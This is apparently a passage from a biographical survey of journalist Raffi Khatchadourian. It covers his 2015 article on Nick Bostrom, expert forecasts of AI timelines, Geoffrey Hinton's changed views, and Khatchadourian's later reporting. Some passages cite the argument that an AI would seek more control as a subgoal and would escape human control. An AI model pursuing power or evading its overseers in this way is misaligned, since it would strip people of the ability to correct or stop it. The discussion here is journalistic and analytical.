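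David McAllester, a researcher at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, was thinking about a longer period. He had led a panel on long-term risks at a meeting of AI researchers in Asilomar, California, where most participants were sceptical. "I am uncomfortable saying that we are ninety-nine per cent certain" of being safe for fifty years, he told Khatchadourian. Etzioni's remark about five to ten years does not contradict this, because someone can think AI is decades off and still believe there is more than a one per cent chance of serious trouble within fifty years. They disagree about whether such a chance justifies work now.

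Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, thought it did. He told researchers about the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark the next day, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell said that AI still needed breakthroughs, but that they "can happen overnight". He added that, as far as he knew, nobody had shown that the problems Bostrom described were not real.

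The story is a warning against relying on an expert's confidence that something is impossible. It does not show that a breakthrough is near, and AI's own history includes many predictions of progress that were too optimistic. In 1955, for example, the founders of the field proposed a summer project that they expected to produce a significant advance on language, abstraction or self-improvement. Russell also shifted the burden of proof to the sceptics, while Etzioni left it with those who were worried. Bostrom would answer Etzioni that history cannot supply the evidence, because nobody would survive an extinction to record it. That is a fair point about extinction, but people could still look for evidence of how fast AI was improving and whether existing systems were hard to control.

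Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and writer at Microsoft, objected to treating the matter as a debate. "This is not an honest conversation," he said. In his view, people thought it was about technology, but it was "really about religion", a way of coping with the human condition. Khatchadourian included a good deal that fits this view, such as the frozen bodies and Bostrom's comparison of merging with other minds to religious ideas of heaven. But people can hold a belief for emotional reasons and still be right, and Lanier did not answer the argument about goals and control in these remarks.

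Khatchadourian thought that deep learning, in which layered networks find patterns in huge quantities of data, had begun to shift opinion in the field. In October 2014 the MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio predicted that it would take at least twenty more years of basic research before machines could describe the content of a picture. A month later Google announced a system that wrote captions. Poggio told Khatchadourian that it merely associated objects with words and did not understand what it saw, though he admitted that human intelligence might be the same thing. His doubt was reasonable at the time. The Royal Society's *Machine learning conference report* includes an example of the same problem from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who worked at Google. Hinton's network captioned a photograph as a child "holding a stuffed animal", but it was unclear whether it had recognised the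 holding or guessed the most likely word.

### Forecasts in different units

The article reports that the median answer in Bostrom's poll of AI researchers gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2050, but the median for the whole poll was 2040. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked four groups when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", assuming no major disruption to science. Of the 549 people they contacted in 2012 and 2013, 170 replied. The median year for an even chance was 2050 among the most-cited AI authors and among members of a Greek AI association, and 2040 among people who had attended conferences on general AI. Khatchadourian may have used the figure for the most-cited authors without saying so.

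He called such surveys "unscientific". *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) later pointed out that only 29 of the 170 were leading experts, while 72 had come from a general-AI conference, where people are likely to be enthusiasts. But the two groups' answers differed by only ten years. It is harder to know what the 71 highly cited authors who did not reply would have said.

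Müller and Bostrom also asked questions closer to the article's main subject, but Khatchadourian did not report the answers. The median respondent gave only a 10 per cent chance that machines would greatly surpass people within two years of being able to do most jobs, and a 75 per cent chance within thirty. The most-cited authors gave 5 and 50 per cent. On average, respondents put the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome at 18 per cent, and the most-cited authors at 8 per cent.

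Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist, told Khatchadourian there was a 25 per cent chance of AI by 2030 and a 10 per cent chance that it would never come. These figures are compatible with an even chance by 2050, since Sutton gave lower odds for an earlier date. Hinton said "No sooner than 2070", which is incompatible with an even chance by 2050, and later events showed that he was much too confident.

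### "Too sweet"

Hinton gave his forecast at the Royal Society in London on 22 May 2015, at a conference on machine learning with more than 150 delegates. Khatchadourian had travelled there from Oxford with Bostrom, who assured the audience that he was not against technology and that it would be "tragic" if machine intelligence never reached its full capacity. One listener objected that people could not even control computer worms. Bostrom replied that people who thought the problem hopeless and people who thought it would solve itself both had an excuse for doing nothing.

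Khatchadourian writes that Bostrom "avoided talk of existential risk" in the speech. However, the Royal Society's summary of the day, *Machine learning* (2015), reports that he described the benefits of superintelligent machines "but also the existential risk". Bostrom may have been tactful at the start and blunter later, but the article makes him sound more guarded than the hosts' summary does.

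Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, which Google had bought, told the same audience that he planned to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. His system had learned to play Atari games with no instruction except to improve its score, but it still failed at long-range planning that a five-year-old could manage.

As the meeting ended, Khatchadourian found Hinton talking to Bostrom in a crowd of researchers. Hinton said he was in "the camp that is hopeless", because he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why, in that case, he was doing the research. Hinton replied that he could offer the standard justifications, but really "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

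Hinton's remarks reminded Khatchadourian of Robert Oppenheimer, who said of the atomic bomb that scientists go ahead with something "technically sweet" and argue about what to do with it afterwards. Khatchadourian does not say whether Hinton intended the comparison, but it suits what Hinton said, because he had just named a harm he expected from his own field and given curiosity as his reason for carrying on.

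Hinton was talking about governments misusing AI, and he turned to Bostrom's problem only when Khatchadourian asked whether people could control it. He said that was like asking whether a child can control his parents, and that less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. In a 2023 podcast interview, The New Yorker's *Geoffrey Hinton*, he called himself "a kind of latecomer to worrying about the risks". He had already seen the difficulty in 2015, though he thought then that it was more than fifty years away.

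## Reception of the AI article, the fate of its forecasts, and his later work (2015–2026)

Early readers of "The Doomsday Invention" liked it, though some of the praise came from Bostrom's allies. On 17 November 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published a summary titled *From The New Yorker*, in which Conn (2015) called the article "a highly recommended read". Bostrom sat on the institute's scientific advisory board, and Khatchadourian had quoted its co-founder Max Tegmark and described a conference it held in Puerto Rico. Conn also defined existential risk, one of the article's central ideas, more loosely than Khatchadourian, who had kept to Bostrom's narrower meaning. She included any risk that could "at least destroy civilization as we know it", which would cover a collapse from which people later recovered.

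The physicist Steve Hsu, who often met Bostrom at scientific gatherings, thought Khatchadourian's article was a great profile. Afflictor's blog post *Courage And Spiritual Nobility Are No Match For Machines* called it "the best profile yet of the philosopher", and the newsletter NextDraft recommended it in *Barbied Wire*. A computer science course at the University of Southern California later used the article as a reading, in a copy printed in 2020 under the web title "The Philosopher of Doomsday".

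There is little substantial criticism of the article on record, either from AI researchers or from Bostrom's supporters. They argued about his book instead.

### Etzioni's survey

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who had told Khatchadourian he wanted to see evidence, asked AI researchers when superintelligence would arrive. Of those who responded, 67.5 per cent chose "more than 25 years", about a quarter thought it would never come, and roughly 7.5 per cent expected it by 2041. Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years off as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

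Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that Etzioni had drawn a conclusion about danger from a question about timing. Russell had answered "more than 25 years", and he was worried. They compared the risk to climate change, which people take seriously even though its worst effects are decades away. They also pointed out that Bostrom had asked about danger directly. More than half of the most-cited researchers who replied to him saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad".

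Only 29 of those researchers had replied, so "more than half" could mean fifteen people, and the figure combines disappointing and catastrophic outcomes. It is weak evidence that experts were alarmed. But the objection to Etzioni's reasoning doesn't depend on that figure, because a survey about dates cannot show what people think of the risk.

Etzioni answered on 2 November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous researcher who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he agreed with his critics that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He still held that claims about the risk should be based on data. He wrote that "time will tell" on the remaining disagreements.

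### What happened to the forecasts

The sceptics' forecasts about timing have held up poorly. Etzioni had told Khatchadourian that nobody responsible would predict anything "remotely like A.I." within five to ten years, and the ten years ended in November 2025. By then hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots that could hold a conversation, write an essay and produce a working computer program. Whether those systems matched human intelligence is debatable, but they met the low standard of "remotely like A.I." Edward Feigenbaum's estimate of "eons away" has held up even less well than Etzioni's.

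Khatchadourian's own statement that no programmer had created code that could substantially improve itself was a fair account of the past in 2015, but it no longer describes the field. In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", its term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

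A follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), examined where the agents succeed and fail. These agents are AI systems that work through a task on their own, running programs and checking the results. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs monitoring a training run, but failed at 75 per cent of jobs writing complex code for inference, the stage at which a finished model answers its users. Some researchers were spending $23,000 a day on coding agents.

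This is AI helping to build better AI, which Good's intelligence explosion requires, but the explosion also requires machines to do nearly all of the work. If a research project consisted of equally long tasks done one after another, and agents finished 46 per cent of them instantly, people would still have to do the other 54 per cent, so the project would go only about 1.9 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.54). Real research is less orderly, and agents can work in parallel, but the slowest steps still limit the overall speed. OpenAI similarly said that overall progress would probably not keep up with its measures of coding and experiments. It added that people still set the priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

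Events have also moved faster than Bostrom expected. In *Superintelligence* he wrote that the median answers in his survey gave too little probability to later dates, so he leaned towards a slower arrival than his respondents. By September 2025 he was saying "It's all happening now" and thought the world was on track towards machines as intelligent as people (Al-Sibai, 2025, *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*).

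Two less prominent remarks in the article have held up better than the forecast dates. Tom Mitchell, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon, told Khatchadourian that the distance to AI depended on what intelligence is made of. If the brain used a million separate tricks, one for smell and another for recognising faces, AI was very far away. If it used a couple of dozen general mechanisms, researchers might already have most of them. Mitchell no longer felt that there were "gaping holes". The same broad family of deep-learning methods now produces systems that write prose, describe pictures and carry out research tasks, which fits his second possibility much better than his first.

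The other remark came from Bostrom's first paper on superintelligence, written in the 1990s. He predicted that people would probably build such machines even if there was no way to guarantee they would be harmless. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked AI companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, noted that Pachocki made this appeal just as the company was describing how its agents were speeding up its research. Pachocki may well be sincere, since a company that stops alone may fall behind. That pressure is much of what Bostrom meant when he called the technology irresistible to business and governments.

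### Hinton changes his mind

Geoffrey Hinton gave the latest date in the article when he told Bostrom in 2015 "No sooner than 2070", at least 55 years away. He has since abandoned that forecast. According to Fortune (2024), he left Google in 2023 after ten years so that he could speak about AI's dangers without corporate constraints. In an interview quoted in WHDH's *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology’s dangers*, he said he had once thought that machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", and added, "Obviously, I no longer think that."

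Fortune gave several reasons for the change. A chatbot had explained to him why a joke he had made up was funny, which he took as a sign that it understood. He was struck by how far the technology had come in five years. He had also come to see that digital systems have an advantage over brains, because identical copies of a network can share whatever one of them learns, while a person who knows quantum mechanics has to teach it to others slowly.

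Hinton's main worry also changed, from governments misusing AI in 2015 to the question of control by November 2023. *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023), the profile of Hinton that The New Yorker eventually ran, quotes him as saying that "get more control" is a subgoal that helps with almost any goal. He said nobody knew how to stop an AI from wanting it. This is very close to the argument Khatchadourian had set out from Bostrom's book eight years earlier.

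When Hinton left Google, reporters returned to the idea behind his "too sweet" remark. AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* opened with Oppenheimer's line about going ahead with something "technically sweet". Hinton had told the New York Times that he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer whenever people asked how he could work on something dangerous. If this was his regular answer, he almost certainly intended the echo of Oppenheimer that Khatchadourian heard in 2015.

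In 2023, according to The Week, Hinton also said that part of him regretted his life's work and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it. In 2015 he had told Bostrom why he stayed in the field. The later answer is more comfortable, because it implies that his staying out would have made no difference.

Hinton's forecasts have since become much shorter. In a New York talk covered by the Taiwanese outlet TechNews in *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026), Hinton, then 78, predicted that AI will surpass human intelligence within his lifetime. That October he responded to an attack on his predictions by Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, and joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. In November he warned of an AI "Chernobyl" in an interview with Kennedy (2026),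 in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*. In 2015 he expected progress to be slower than it was, so that mistake doesn't support the idea that he habitually exaggerates. But he was wrong by decades then, and his newer forecasts could be wrong by expecting progress too soon.

### The end of the institute

The Future of Humanity Institute closed before much of this happened. On 16 April 2024, it replaced its website with a short statement announcing the closure after 19 years. According to *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), a chapter of a book about people who work to prevent catastrophes, the institute attributed the closure in the statement to "increasing administrative headwinds" from Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Bostrom called it "death by bureaucracy".

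Ough drew on Khatchadourian's article for his account of Bostrom's youth, quoting its description of the "euphoric insight" that Bostrom had in a forest clearing after reading German philosophy. Khatchadourian had called the institute a "philosophical radar station". Ough also covered work that the article had passed over, writing that the institute's researchers were among the first to do experimental work on making AI follow human intentions. Two of them, Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, later helped to create reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind that people prefer. Every major language model now depends on this method. It is a partial, practical answer to the control problem, and the 2015 article gave little hint that people from Bostrom's institute would help to develop one.

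### Back to other subjects

Khatchadourian soon turned from AI to other subjects. Apart from the second Assange profile, his articles over the next few years were about undiscovered microbes, the landscape photographer Edward Burtynsky, films whose viewers choose the plot, and the science-fiction writer N. K. Jemisin.

Several later pieces dealt with technologies that their users could no longer control. "The Burn List" (2019) was about Tiversa, a Pittsburgh company that searched file-sharing networks for documents people had exposed by accident. Longform summed it up as the firm's "rise and stunning collapse". His 2020 article on space junk asked whether anyone could clear away the millions of man-made objects circling the Earth before they caused a disaster. Every collision produces fragments that can cause further collisions. "Family Secrets" (November 2021) dealt with genetic genealogy,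 in which investigators compare DNA from a crime scene with profiles that people have uploaded to trace their relatives. Even if the match is only a distant cousin, investigators can build out the cousin's family tree until it leads to a suspect, who may never have taken a DNA test.

### "Ghost Walls"

"Ghost Walls" (April 2021), the most ambitious of the later articles, covers China's mass detention of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other minorities in the western region of Xinjiang. It follows Anar Sabit, an ethnic Kazakh who grew up in the small Xinjiang city of Kuytun and emigrated to Canada in 2014. She went back in 2017 after her father died. When she tried to leave again, officials stopped her at the airport, and she ended up in a re-education camp. Longform described the article as the story of a woman struggling to free herself while detention and surveillance dominated the lives of those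 around her.

He had written about mass persecution through a few people's lives before, in "A Century of Silence" (January 2015), which followed one family through the Armenian genocide and its aftermath. In Xinjiang, the persecution was still happening, and the authorities kept independent reporters away from the camps. He could not witness his subject's ordeal, so he relied on her memories.

Fact-checking can verify only part of this kind of reporting. A checker can confirm when Sabit flew to China and when she left, and can compare her description of a camp with official documents and other former detainees' accounts, but nobody outside can confirm what a guard said to her in a locked room. Unlike the officials in Khatchadourian's Sahara article, Sabit had no policy to promote. However, she was a victim describing her captors, and she could only infer an officer's reasons for holding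 her.

"Ghost Walls" won the 2022 Robert F. Kennedy Journalism Award for international print, a prize given by Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights.

In May 2022 The New Yorker published his profile of Matthew Wong, a self-taught Canadian painter who had died in 2019. As with his profile of Adam Gadahn, Khatchadourian could not interview his subject.

### Awards and the whaling fellowship

Biographies of him differ on how many times he has been a finalist for a National Magazine Award. EVN Report counts two nominations, for "Azzam the American" and for "Secrets of Edgewood", the multimedia companion to his article on the Army's drug tests. The Safina Center, an American conservation organisation, counts three, two of them for profiles. Both counts could be right if EVN Report used an older biography, which seems likely because it also leaves out the 2022 Kennedy award. The third nomination would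 then be for a later profile, probably the one of Wong, though the Safina Center does not name it. The centre also says that the Overseas Press Club and the James Beard Foundation have "honored" his work, while EVN Report says only that they short-listed it.

The Safina Center gave him a fellowship, listed among its 2023 projects, to research whaling and the conflict over whales in the 1970s and 1980s. His 2007 article "Neptune's Navy" was about Paul Watson, who began campaigning against whalers in those years. At EVN Report's festival in Yerevan, he interviewed other writers on stage, including Ben Mauk, who had also reported on the Xinjiang camps for The New Yorker. No article by Khatchadourian from 2023 to 2026 has been found, nor any further reporting by him on AI.
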